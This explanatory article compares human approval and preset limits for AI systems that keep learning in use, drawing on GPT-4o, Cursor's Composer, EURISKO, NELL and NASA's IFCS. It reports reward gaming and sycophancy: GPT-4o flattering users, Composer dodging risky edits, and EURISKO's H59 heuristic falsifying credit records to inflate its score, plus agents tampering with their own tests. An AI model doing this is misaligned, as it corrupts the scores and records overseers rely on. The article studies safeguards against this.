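# Human approval or automatic adaptation within preset limits in AI systems that keep learning

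## The choice between human approval and preset limits

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system is in use. An insulin pump that adjusts its doses to one patient's readings does this, as does a coding assistant that writes notes for its own later sessions. Most AI products still use a static model, one that does not change while in use. To change the model's behavior, the developer trains a new version and replaces the old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The evaluation is useful because the model is frozen first, so the public uses the same model that passed the tests.

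A system that keeps learning produces candidate updates, which are new facts, rules, settings or sets of model weights that it has not yet put into use. Its designers have to decide how these updates take effect. With human approval, an update takes effect only after a person accepts it. With preset limits, people set conditions in advance, and any update that meets them takes effect without a person reviewing it. A single system can use human approval for some updates and preset limits for others.

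### Updates people can read and updates they can't

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts continual learning by where the new material is kept. It may stay in the text of the current session and be lost when the session ends. It may be saved in an external store that the system can use in later sessions, such as a memory file or a collection of skills (written instructions or procedures that a language-model agent saves and reuses). Or it may change the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network affects the next.

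Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly look up notes in a separate database while their weights stay frozen, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers have good reason to keep the weights frozen. Training on new material tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that adjusted itself after every conversation.

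Human approval depends most on whether a person can read the update. A reviewer can read a rule, object to one word of it and later delete it. The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* rates the risks of continual learning as much worse when updates are unbounded and opaque than when they are bounded and legible, and treats both as matters of degree. A change to the weights is usually at the opaque end, where the reviewer sees a statement of its purpose and some test results.

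That statement can be badly wrong. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained two mid-sized language models on a simple office policy: file science and technology news under "Business". Both models learned to do it, refiling about 83% of such articles. But around 90% of all the decisions that the training changed had nothing to do with sorting news, and accuracy on those other questions fell by 7 to 11 points. "Business" had been option C in every training question, and the models had learned to favor that letter. Shuffling the options eliminated the accuracy loss and most of the unrelated changes, though by no means all. Anyone asked to approve "file science news under Business" would have said yes, even though it did not describe what the models had learned.

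### The path of an update

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) sets out seven steps for adding new knowledge: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. In its hospital example, a clinician proposes adding a newly discovered marker for a rare disease to the diagnostic rules. Specialists check the proposal for conflicts with existing rules, a simulation runs the new rule on five years of old cases, and authorized reviewers approve it. The rule then goes live under a new version number and becomes the reference for later work (the "anchor" step). If alerts suddenly spike, the system rolls back to the earlier version.

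Acceptance tests, the automatic checks that a candidate update must pass before use, belong in the validation and simulation steps. They are mainly used to catch regressions, which are losses of performance on something the system previously did correctly. Human approval and preset limits can share all of these steps and tests. The two approaches differ at the fourth step, where human approval requires a person to sign off, while preset limits allow an update that has passed its tests to go straight into use.

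Human approval can fail to stop a harmful update. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The update was made by developers, not learned by the system on its own, but it went through every step of OpenAI's review. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that review. The automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but no test measured flattery, and the people who could have stopped the release approved it because the other results were good. Monitoring and rollback limited how long the problem lasted. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began a rollback that took about a day.

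The same route can be very quick. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects the reactions, adjusts the model's weights, runs test suites to look for significant regressions, and deploys the new version if the results are good. They do not mention whether a person approves each version.

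Human oversight can also mean approving a learned rule or approving a single action. Kang and colleagues require a clinician to sign before a system changes one patient's high-risk medication. If the clinician errs, the mistake affects one patient, and the next case gets a new decision. In contrast, a person approves the diagnostic rule about the new marker once, and the system then applies it to every patient who matches it. Limits can likewise apply to actions or to learning. A payment system that refuses any transfer above $500,000 has a limit on its actions that holds whatever the system has learned, but doesn't restrict what it may learn.

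### A fraud filter

Suppose a bank's fraud filter holds every transfer above $5,000 for a check, and the bank lets the filter move that threshold by itself anywhere between $4,000 and $6,000. When thieves start sending amounts just under $5,000, the filter detects the pattern and lowers its threshold to $4,600. Nobody needs to approve the change, because whoever chose the range had to accept that a $4,000 threshold would delay the most honest customers and a $6,000 threshold would let the most fraud through, and $4,600 lies between the two.

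In April the filter produces a different kind of candidate update, which would flag any payment made between midnight and 5 a.m. to a payee the customer has never paid before. The rule may be excellent, but it relies on the hour and the payee's history, which played no part in choosing the range. It would stop even a $30 payment. It would most affect nurses and taxi drivers who do their banking after a late shift, and nobody at the bank has counted them. The threshold stays at $4,600, so the rule breaks no limit, but it is new knowledge that the range doesn't cover. A safe design sends such updates to a person, because otherwise a limit on one number would allow every change that leaves that number alone.

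The line between a setting and a rule depends partly on how engineers design the system. If they had given the filter a setting for "extra suspicion at night" and left it at zero, the filter could have come close to the April rule by raising that setting.

A new rule doesn't always need human approval either, provided that someone has built a test suited to new rules. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), an automatic check judged 198 updates to programs that draw conclusions from data. About a third of the updates were new decision rules, and for those the check added matching test scenarios. It approved 117 updates, kept every version in use within the permitted error rate of 5%, and rejected none that was clearly valid. This took about 447 million simulated datasets. A bank can't simulate its night-shift customers on that scale with any confidence that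 they would behave like the real ones.

### Kinds of limit

The range of $4,000 to $6,000 is the simplest kind of preset limit. Four others are in common use, and the same filter could have all five.

| What the limit governs | In the fraud filter |
|---|---|
| Range of values | The threshold stays between $4,000 and $6,000 |
| Speed of change | The threshold moves by at most $100 a week |
| Minimum performance | Any new threshold must catch at least 90% of last year's confirmed frauds |
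| Scope of use | Updates apply to personal accounts and leave business accounts alone |
| Parts the system may not alter | The log of flagged payments and the customer's right of appeal stay as they are |

A limit on speed gives people time to notice a bad trend, but it is weak on its own. If the bank dropped the range and let the threshold rise by 2% a week, $5,000 would become about $14,000 within a year, though each step would look trivial. In *PS6/23* (2023), Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to manage the risk that small automatic recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms had objected that rerunning performance tests automatically for such models would take too much computing. The regulator kept the expectation and made it part of its general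 rule on model changes.

Usama and Qadir express the same worry as a formula, in which ℓₜ is the share of all decisions that update t changes outside its declared purpose. After T updates, the share of decisions that differ from the original system's, outside every declared purpose, is at most ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T. If each update changes 2% of decisions in this way, the bound reaches 100% after fifty updates and no longer limits the drift. Actual drift may be much smaller, since later updates can undo earlier changes or affect the same decisions again. Still, the growing bound is a reason to limit the total change from a tested version as well as the size of each update.

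A test can only estimate whether an updated system meets a minimum performance limit. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) addresses this for robots that keep learning with a check that computes a lower and an upper bound on the updated robot's performance at each required task. The check accepts the update if every lower bound clears the pass mark, rejects it if any upper bound falls short, and otherwise defers. It admitted 81 of 256 updates with a small testing budget and 229 with ten times that budget, and no admitted update turned out to be below standard in either case. A strict limit with little testing therefore seems to have blocked mostly good updates because there was too little evidence to accept them. A pass mark also protects only what somebody thought to measure, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

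Scope is easy to enforce in the fraud filter, where one line of code can keep an update away from business accounts. A line of code can't limit an update to model weights in this way, because the same weights are used to answer every question. Usama and Qadir therefore test scope after training. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. The old and new models then answer the same live questions, and any changed answer outside the declared area counts as leakage. The method needs no answer key, and if an update causes no leakage, 451 questions are enough to establish with 95% confidence that its leakage rate is below 2%.

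Most of the changes caused by ordinary updates fell outside the scope the developer had declared. One medical update changed 22% of medical answers and 10% of non-medical ones. Because most of the questions were non-medical, only a third of all the changes were within scope. Accuracy on non-medical questions rose by about a percentage point, so the update would have passed a minimum-performance test, even though nearly 8% of those answers had switched between right and wrong. Across the subject and policy updates, the share of changes within scope ranged from about 7% to 36%. Training the new model to match the old one's answers on a sample of ordinary prompts reduced out-of-scope changes enough to pass at a 5% tolerance on multiple-choice decisions, but no update passed in open-ended chat.

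The last kind of limit, on parts the system may not alter, is the firmest when it is built into the design. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that adjust their weights while the file the developer shipped stays the same, and proves that training cannot leave the permitted set. The file is kept unchanged because safety reviews and outside sign-offs apply to that particular file, and changing its weights after release would invalidate them.

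### Approval in advance

Preset limits are a form of human approval, given in advance and for many changes at once. The bank officer who approved the range of $4,000 to $6,000 approved 2,001 whole-dollar thresholds in one decision. The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accept some later changes that a maker declared at the outset. The FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, and the plan lists changes the maker may later make without a new application.

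Reviewing a single update means judging whether that update is good, while setting a limit means judging, with no update to look at, whether the worst one the limit allows would be tolerable. That is manageable for a threshold, because the worst cases are at the two ends of the allowed range. For a model with billions of weights, nobody knows where the worst case is, so the limit has to be based on tests of behavior instead.

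The case for human approval is strongest for a new kind of update. A person can notice a harm that no test measures, ask who the night-shift customers are, and answer for the decision afterwards. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong, and the company's main regret was overruling them. Approval also keeps a known version in use long enough for its test results to be useful. However, it takes reviewers' time and delays good updates along with bad ones.

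The case for preset limits starts from the fact that conditions can change while people review an update. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system which still receives a usable signal of its own success should go on learning from it without waiting for people to decide when and how. They don't consider a fixed system a safe alternative, because it gets worse as conditions change. They cite Cursor's code-completion tool, which after learning from live use made 21% fewer suggestions and had 28% more of them accepted. They also cite the ride service Lyft, which attributes more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to a self-updating system that matches drivers with riders. These figures show that learning in use can improve results, but not that removing human approval caused the improvement, and Lyft ran extensive live experiments before using its system everywhere.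 The number of updates is a simpler argument for preset limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider even automatic testing after every step infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately to each user, and human approval of every step would be even less feasible.

### Four questions

The labels "human approval" and "preset limits" leave four questions open: what may change, what limits the change, who or what monitors it, and who may revise the limits. In the fraud filter, the threshold may change automatically, but the rules may change only with a person's approval. The range and the other limits in the table apply to the threshold.

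Monitoring needs to be planned separately, because an update can satisfy every limit and still go wrong in use. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Through monitoring, the engineers noticed that the share of replies containing edits was falling, and they changed the scoring. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose also building in circuit-breakers, which pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that the system has become hard to predict. At the bank, a circuit-breaker could restore the $5,000 threshold if the number of flagged payments doubles overnight.

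The fourth question is easy to skip. If the filter may widen its own range whenever the threshold reaches the end of it, then the range limits only how fast the threshold moves, and the bank has in effect approved every possible threshold. So someone outside the learning loop, say the bank's head of fraud, has to hold the power to revise the limits. That person will need it fairly soon, because once the bank accepts the night-time rule, the filter could usefully adjust the midnight and 5 a.m. settings too, and somebody has to decide how far.

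## Two early programs that added to their own knowledge: EURISKO and NELL

A bank can keep its fraud filter within a set range because the filter cannot edit that range. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s, could edit nearly all of its own code, including the code that scored its work. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, could not change the test that its new facts had to pass, but it had a different problem because it trained on its own mistakes.

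### Rules that a program could rewrite

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program that looked for new mathematical concepts using heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas to try and which results to keep. AM could add concepts but not heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute its eventual failure to this limit, because AM kept opening up new fields for which it had no suitable heuristics. The obvious next step was to treat heuristics as another field to explore.

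According to *EURISKO* (1983), the early attempts stored each heuristic as two large blocks of code, an IF part and a THEN part, and automatic changes to these blocks almost always produced something useless. Lenat then divided each heuristic among dozens of short labeled fields called slots. One slot holds a quick check of whether the heuristic might apply, another holds a fuller check, and others hold particular kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce valid heuristics.

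Other slots hold information about the entry itself, such as who or what created it and how useful it has been. EURISKO scored usefulness from 0 to 1000, under the name Worth, based on factors such as wasted computing time and how many modifications of the entry had been fruitful. When EURISKO looked for analogies between one weapon in a war game and the others and found little, that weapon's Worth fell from 500 to 400. Other things being equal, the program favored heuristics with a higher Worth.

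Because heuristics were entries like any other, EURISKO could apply heuristics to heuristics. In one case it made a looser version of a heuristic called H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the quick check. The new version passed that check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a condition. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how they did. Two survived, one in altered form. Nobody had to approve these steps in advance.

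Lenat entered EURISKO in a 1981 tournament of a space-war game whose players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program ran simulated battles overnight and turned the outcomes into design rules. Each morning Lenat reviewed the results, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, and after the organizers changed the rules, the program won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

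Most of EURISKO's discoveries in the game were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight on as before.

### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat at first couldn't see why it was rated so highly. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

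This was a loophole in EURISKO's scoring, much like the 101-person crew in the game. The tournament's organizers could close their loopholes because EURISKO could not edit the rulebook. But the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have accessed any safeguard Lenat added there, and he found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent. He settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

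A program can do this without having a goal of escaping its limits. EURISKO tried many changes and kept the ones that scored well. Tampering with the score is often easier than making a discovery, so a search that can alter its own scoring will probably find a way to tamper sooner or later, as some recent AI agents have done with their own tests. The search can also change any limit that the program is able to edit.

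Protecting only the scoring formula might not have been enough. As Lenat tells it, H59 falsified the record of credit for discoveries, and the unchanged formula then gave it the points. Protection therefore has to cover the records used to calculate the score, or at least the code that writes them.

A person's ability to interrupt the program is also worth protecting. EURISKO never handed control to its user. It dealt with interruptions quickly only because some of its rules called for courtesy to users, and Lenat notes that nothing built into the system guaranteed this. EURISKO could rewrite those rules, though Lenat reports no case in which it weakened them.

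Protected scoring would not have stopped every bad update either. EURISKO once produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-written, and by luck it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. If EURISKO had deleted the others first, it could have lost much of what it had learned. A cap on deletions per run would have limited the damage in any order.

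Lenat originally hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next, but he says this always led to bugs. EURISKO also learned to replace one of the programming language's equality tests with a faster, stricter one. Most of these replacements were errors, though a few improved its code. A related experiment exposed a bug in the language, which programmers fixed immediately.

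These anecdotes come from Lenat, who built the program. He describes the protected code in one sentence and reports no test of how well the protection worked. It never had a long trial, because EURISKO didn't run for a sustained period. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that Lenat had concluded EURISKO's performance would quickly level off.

### How NELL turned web pages into beliefs

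Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon built NELL to run indefinitely, each day collecting more facts from the web and getting better at reading. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a 67-day run. The researchers supplied 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Much of the text NELL read came from a stored collection of 500 million web pages.

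NELL then repeated the same cycle, about once a day:

1. Several reading programs look for new facts. One uses phrases, so that "mayor of X" suggests that X is a city. Another finds lists and tables where known cities appear beside unfamiliar names. A third judges a name by its form, for instance by its last word.
2. Each program submits its finds as candidate facts, with a probability for each.
3. A program called the Knowledge Integrator promotes a candidate to a "belief" if one reading program gives it a probability above 0.9, or if more than one program has proposed it.
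4. The reading programs retrain on the enlarged stock of beliefs, and the cycle starts again.

In the terms used earlier, a candidate fact is a candidate update, and the Knowledge Integrator applies a preset limit. The researchers wrote the promotion rule by hand, and NELL could not change it.

The phrase reader calculated the probability from the number of accepted phrases that pointed to the same name. For c phrases, the probability is 1 − 0.5ᶜ. One phrase gives 0.5, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so four phrases were enough to promote a fact without support from the other programs. Each accepted phrase halves the estimated chance of error, regardless of its quality.

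NELL also would not promote a name to a category if the name already belonged to an incompatible one. It would promote a pair of names to a relation only if each was the kind of thing the relation required. It could add at most 250 beliefs per category or relation in each cycle, and it could not withdraw a belief once it had promoted it.

The researchers relied on the reading programs making different mistakes. If two programs are each wrong about one name in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one name in a hundred, so their agreement would be strong evidence that they are right.

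NELL also learned inference rules, such as "an athlete in the NBA plays basketball", and these did need human approval. Every ten cycles, a person spent a few minutes reviewing the new rules and accepted 92% of them. Slides from Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues' 2010 talk *Never Ending Learning* list some of the rejected rules. One would have put every basketball team in the NBA, which a person would know is wrong because colleges have teams too. NELL had 35 examples supporting the rule and none against it, presumably because the web pages it read were mostly about NBA teams.

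### Mistakes that became training data

NELL completed 66 cycles in 67 days and promoted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of beliefs that were true. Multiplying their figures gives the number of false beliefs in the last column.

| Cycles | Beliefs added | Estimated precision | False beliefs added |
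|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

Overall precision was 74%. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, far too small to explain a fall in precision from 90% to 57%. NELL added facts at nearly the same rate throughout, but by the end it was adding false ones almost four times as fast as at the start.

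Part of the decline was to be expected, because NELL found the easiest facts, those repeated on many pages, early on and then needed more accurate readers to keep the same precision. But its mistakes also led to further mistakes. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Web pages often include the phrase "cookies are enabled in", referring to a browser, so the phrase reader learned that whatever is "enabled in" something is a baked good. It then classified "persistent cookies", the files that websites leave on a computer, as baked goods. The program that classifies names by their form did the same, because it had learned that names ending in "cookies" refer to baked goods. Since both programs gave the same result, NELL promoted it to a belief and would train on it in the next cycle.

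The two programs agreed because both had learned from the same entry. Their errors were not independent, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the one-in-a-hundred figure implies. Carlson and colleagues don't measure how much of the overall decline came from such errors and how much from harder facts.

The damage varied widely between categories. In the last third of the run, the sampled beliefs about scientists and record labels were all correct, and those about cities were 96% correct. For card games, precision fell from 40% to 20% to zero. Online casinos had filled the web with spam, and NELL recorded "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as a card game. In those last 22 cycles it added 2,472 entries as card games, or about 112 per cycle, which was less than half of what the cap allowed. The limit on speed therefore never restricted a category where every sampled entry was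 wrong.

The category of emotions deteriorated in the same way over a longer period. Mitchell and colleagues' slides show that NELL began with shame, guilt and regret, which it found through phrases such as "tears of". After 100 cycles it had 2,636 emotions, and the latest included "policy relevance" and "full support". It also had 490 phrases for finding emotions, among them "other countries have expressed" and "browser with JavaScript". With so many phrases, a name could match four bad ones fairly easily, and the formula would still give it a probability of about 0.94. Nobody had changed the threshold of 0.9, but meeting it meant much less because the evidence had become less reliable.

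Mitchell and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper that a system that learns on its own can check whether its beliefs are consistent with one another, but can't directly check whether they are correct. If NELL reads something false and also infers it from other false beliefs, the two will match. Nearly five years into its run, NELL still strongly favored classifying phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sports teams, including "defence layer" but also "cloud layer". It had no easy way to detect that most such phrases are not sports positions.

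### Correction every ten cycles

The researchers began regular corrections at cycle 100. Every ten cycles they reviewed NELL's categories and relations, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 182 in the first round, about three quarters needed little or no correction, with an estimated precision of 90% or more, and the other 45 needed a lot. The researchers corrected these quickly by picking the cycle after which the entries had gone bad, deleting everything NELL had added to that category or relation since, and labeling a few of the errors as negative examples. This rolled back each one separately, without changing the rest of the system.

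If every category and relation took the full five minutes, the first round took about 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a public account of the project, mentions only "a few minutes" every two weeks, which seems too low unless it means the time per category. Either way, correction took far less time than approving each belief would have. Reviewing the 242,453 beliefs from the first 67 days at ten seconds each would have taken about 670 hours. The time correction takes depends mainly on the number of categories, because a reviewer who sees that the latest entries under card games are all spam doesn't need to read every one.

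The slides estimate that the precision of NELL's whole set of beliefs fell from 90% to 75% and then 71%, but had risen to 87% by October 2010, after the corrections had started. No uncorrected copy of NELL ran alongside for comparison, and deleting false beliefs raises precision immediately, whether or not the system then learns any better. The rise therefore shows that the corrections removed many errors, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented new ones. Even at 87%, about 57,000 of NELL's 440,000 beliefs would have been false.

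Mitchell and colleagues think the corrections probably improved NELL's learning, but only temporarily. For their 2015 paper, they retrained NELL on the beliefs it had held at each of ten points in its history, then checked each version's ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. The version from cycle 166 did better than most of those from the next few years. It came at the end of a 67-cycle period in which NELL received 31% of all the human feedback it got in almost five years.

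Precision on this test later recovered, reaching 85% by November 2014. NELL then held about 89 million beliefs, some 2 million of them with high confidence. People were still correcting its errors, averaging 2.4 corrections per category or relation per month over the whole period, and much of the feedback now came from visitors to NELL's website. The researchers had also added new ways of reading, including one that used images, and NELL could now remove old beliefs as well as add new ones. Neither human correction nor NELL's own learning can therefore explain the long-run improvement alone.

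### Protected code and reviewed content

The four questions get quite different answers for the two programs.

| | EURISKO | NELL in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What could change | Concepts, heuristics and most of the program's own code | Beliefs, reading methods and inference rules |
| What limited the change | Worth scores, and later a protected core | A confidence threshold, consistency checks and a cap per cycle |
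| Who monitored it | Lenat, after about every 12 hours of machine time | The research team, every ten cycles from cycle 100 |
| Who could revise the limits | The program as well as Lenat, until he protected the core | The research team |

A protected core like EURISKO's would not have solved NELL's problem, because NELL already couldn't change its threshold. Someone had to check what NELL had learned, which was easy because it takes no training to see that "full support" isn't an emotion. H59 was much harder to judge. Lenat could read the whole heuristic but still had to watch it run before he understood it. Its score of 999 attracted his attention, but a heuristic that had given itself only enough false credit to reach 700 might have passed for a good one.

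Lenat's morning reviews were still useful because they removed bad heuristics that would have wasted a lot of computing time. But they couldn't secure EURISKO by themselves, because its heuristics could alter a safeguard between reviews.

The two projects seem to support opposite conclusions about how much of a learner should be fixed. In 2015 Mitchell and colleagues listed NELL's unchangeable parts, such as its method for picking out noun phrases, among its weaknesses. They recommended leaving as much of a system's behavior open to learning as possible, since any fixed part may eventually limit the rest. Lenat had started with almost everything open to change and had to close some of it. The two views are compatible if the fixed part is small and contains whatever scores the learner. A system can test a new method for finding noun phrases by checking whether it leads to more correct beliefs,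 but it can't test a new scoring rule in the same way, because it uses the score to tell better from worse.

As NELL grew, human approval moved to rarer kinds of update. In 2010 its researchers reviewed inference rules one by one and approved 486 of the first 565. By 2015 NELL had learned tens of thousands of rules, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a manual check before use only for new kinds of relation, such as which drug has which side effect. NELL had added 62 of those.

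## A NASA aircraft whose controller learned in flight

Lenat kept a small part of EURISKO's code where the rest of the program could not modify it, but both were still parts of one program. NASA engineers used a stronger separation for a neural network that helped fly an F-15 fighter. The network ran on one computer, and the final check on its commands ran on others.

The Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), a project of NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, aimed to keep damaged aircraft controllable, so that survival would depend less on a pilot's skill and luck. Ordinary flight control software can cope with moderate surprises, but not with every sudden change. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel,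 which made it less stable than its control system could handle.

The IFCS network could change its weights 80 times a second. Nobody can approve updates at that rate, so the network learned within preset limits in flight. People chose which version to fly, and between flights they revised the network and its limits.

### From the pilot's stick to a learned correction

The aircraft carried two sets of control software. Each test began with the conventional set in charge. The pilot could then switch to an experimental set, which worked in four steps:

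1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model calculates how a healthy aircraft with good handling would respond.
2. A fixed controller uses simplified equations of flight to work out which control-surface movements should produce that response.
3. The controller compares the aircraft's measured motion with the reference model and compensates for the difference.
4. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add a learned correction for errors that the fixed controller leaves behind.

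Each network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch error and the angle at which the wing meets the air. If b is one input, w its weight and Z the error signal, the weight changes at the rate

−G(Zb + L|Z|w)

Here G is the learning rate, and the term with L pulls the weight back toward zero so that it doesn't grow too large. If damage halves the aircraft's response to a pitch command, the error persists and the weights keep changing until the added correction has reduced it.

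*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, cites a mathematical proof that the weights and the errors stay bounded under this method. The proof doesn't cover computer failures, and an aircraft whose errors stay bounded can still be unpleasant to fly.

The networks ran on an added research computer with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this simplified the hardware and software but left no second channel to compensate for a fault. The fixed controller, the conventional software and the safety limits all ran on the main flight computers, which had four redundant channels. In *F-15 IFCS*, Bosworth calls the arrangement a "limited authority system".

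### Why the first safety limit acted too late

The engineers limited the learning itself in three ways. They chose the learning rates, capped the size of each weight, and set "dead zones", thresholds below which the network ignored an error. They set these thresholds by flying a healthy simulated aircraft fairly hard, measuring the errors and adding 20%, so a healthy aircraft would rarely cause any learning.

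These settings were stored in files on the research computer, so they offered little protection if that computer failed. The worst case the engineers considered was a "hardover", in which a faulty command pushes a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. Their first safeguard was a monitor that switched back to the conventional software whenever the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations.

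In simulation, the monitor acted too slowly. After a pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g (six times normal gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the aircraft never reached the sideways acceleration that would have triggered the monitor, yet Larson and colleagues judged the response unacceptable. Because a limit on the aircraft's motion can act only after a bad command has had some effect, the engineers added a limit on the command itself.

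### The floating limiter

The "floating limiter" lets the correction change at any speed within a narrow window, and the window itself moves slowly. A simple cap on the size of the correction would not have worked well, because a badly damaged aircraft may need a large, lasting correction to fly straight, and a cap high enough to allow that would also allow a dangerous jolt.

Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the window's upper edge at step n:

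U(n) = the smaller of s(n) + Δ and U(n − 1) + R × t

Here s is the network's command, Δ is the distance the window extends above it, R is the fastest rate at which the edge may move outward, and t is the time since the last step. The lower edge follows the same rule in reverse. Three further rules apply:

- If the command reaches an edge, the limiter holds it there, starts a counter and signals the network to stop learning.
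- If the command moves back inside the window, the counter returns to zero. If it stays at the edge too long, the conventional software takes over.
- If the command reaches a fixed outer limit, the conventional software takes over at once.

In an example with invented numbers, the limiter runs ten times a second, Δ is 10, and the upper edge can rise by at most 2 per step. The outer limit is 40, and the conventional software takes over on the third consecutive step at the edge. The command starts at 0, so the upper edge starts at 10.

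In a normal correction, the command rises to 8 in one step and then settles at 5. It stays below the upper edge, which moves to 12 and then 14, so the whole correction reaches the controls.

In a fast error, the command jumps to 30 and stays there. The limit rises to 12, then 14, then 16, and the controls receive no more than the limit at each step. Learning stops when the command first reaches the limit, and the conventional software takes over at the third step.

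In the case of a slow error, the command rises by 1 per step. The edge can move twice as fast, so it stays 10 above the command and the counter never starts. After four seconds the command reaches 40, and the outer limit ends the test.

The slow error therefore sent a command of 40 to the controls, while the fast one reached only 16. A wrong command that rose slowly to 35 and stayed there would have broken no rule. A limiter that allows the large, slow corrections a damaged aircraft needs also allows large errors that build up slowly. The outer limit serves the same purpose as a cap on total change in a system that makes many small updates.

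In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues repeated the fault at half-second intervals throughout each test maneuver, so a 20-second maneuver required 40 simulations. They compared the forces with what the airframe could bear. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of its design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

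Monitoring more signals might have caught some problems earlier. Napolitano and colleagues at West Virginia University first considered 36 signals, including the sum of the network's weights, and found that any of them could be the first to show a fault. In one simulation, the network's weights went out of bounds while its output stayed in bounds. NASA needed a scheme that was simpler to validate, so the researchers reduced the list to three tracking errors and three network outputs.

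### What the pilot could do

The pilot didn't approve the network's individual changes, but the pilot and control room controlled when it was engaged. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards. Engineers on the ground could watch the weights change on their screens, and the pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

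Disengaging the system also had to be safe, because suddenly switching control software can jolt the aircraft. The pilots required any jolt to stay within 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways of steady flight, and the engineers tuned the limiter in a simulator to meet that requirement. During test flights, the pilots deliberately disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls, and every transition was mild.

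The fallback worked because the damage was simulated, and switching to the conventional software also removed it. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional software might not be able to control the plane, in which case a limiter that switched to it too readily would be a hazard.

### Flying a destabilized aircraft

The F-15 had canards, small extra wings near the front, which normally moved with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the aircraft stable. To simulate the first kind of damage, the engineers multiplied that movement by a factor. A factor of 1 was normal, and lower factors, including negative ones, made the aircraft less stable.

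Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and tracked a target through a 3 g turn. They flew these tasks with no failure, with the failure alone, and with the failure and the network together. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). They also rated the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's movements and keep it swinging.

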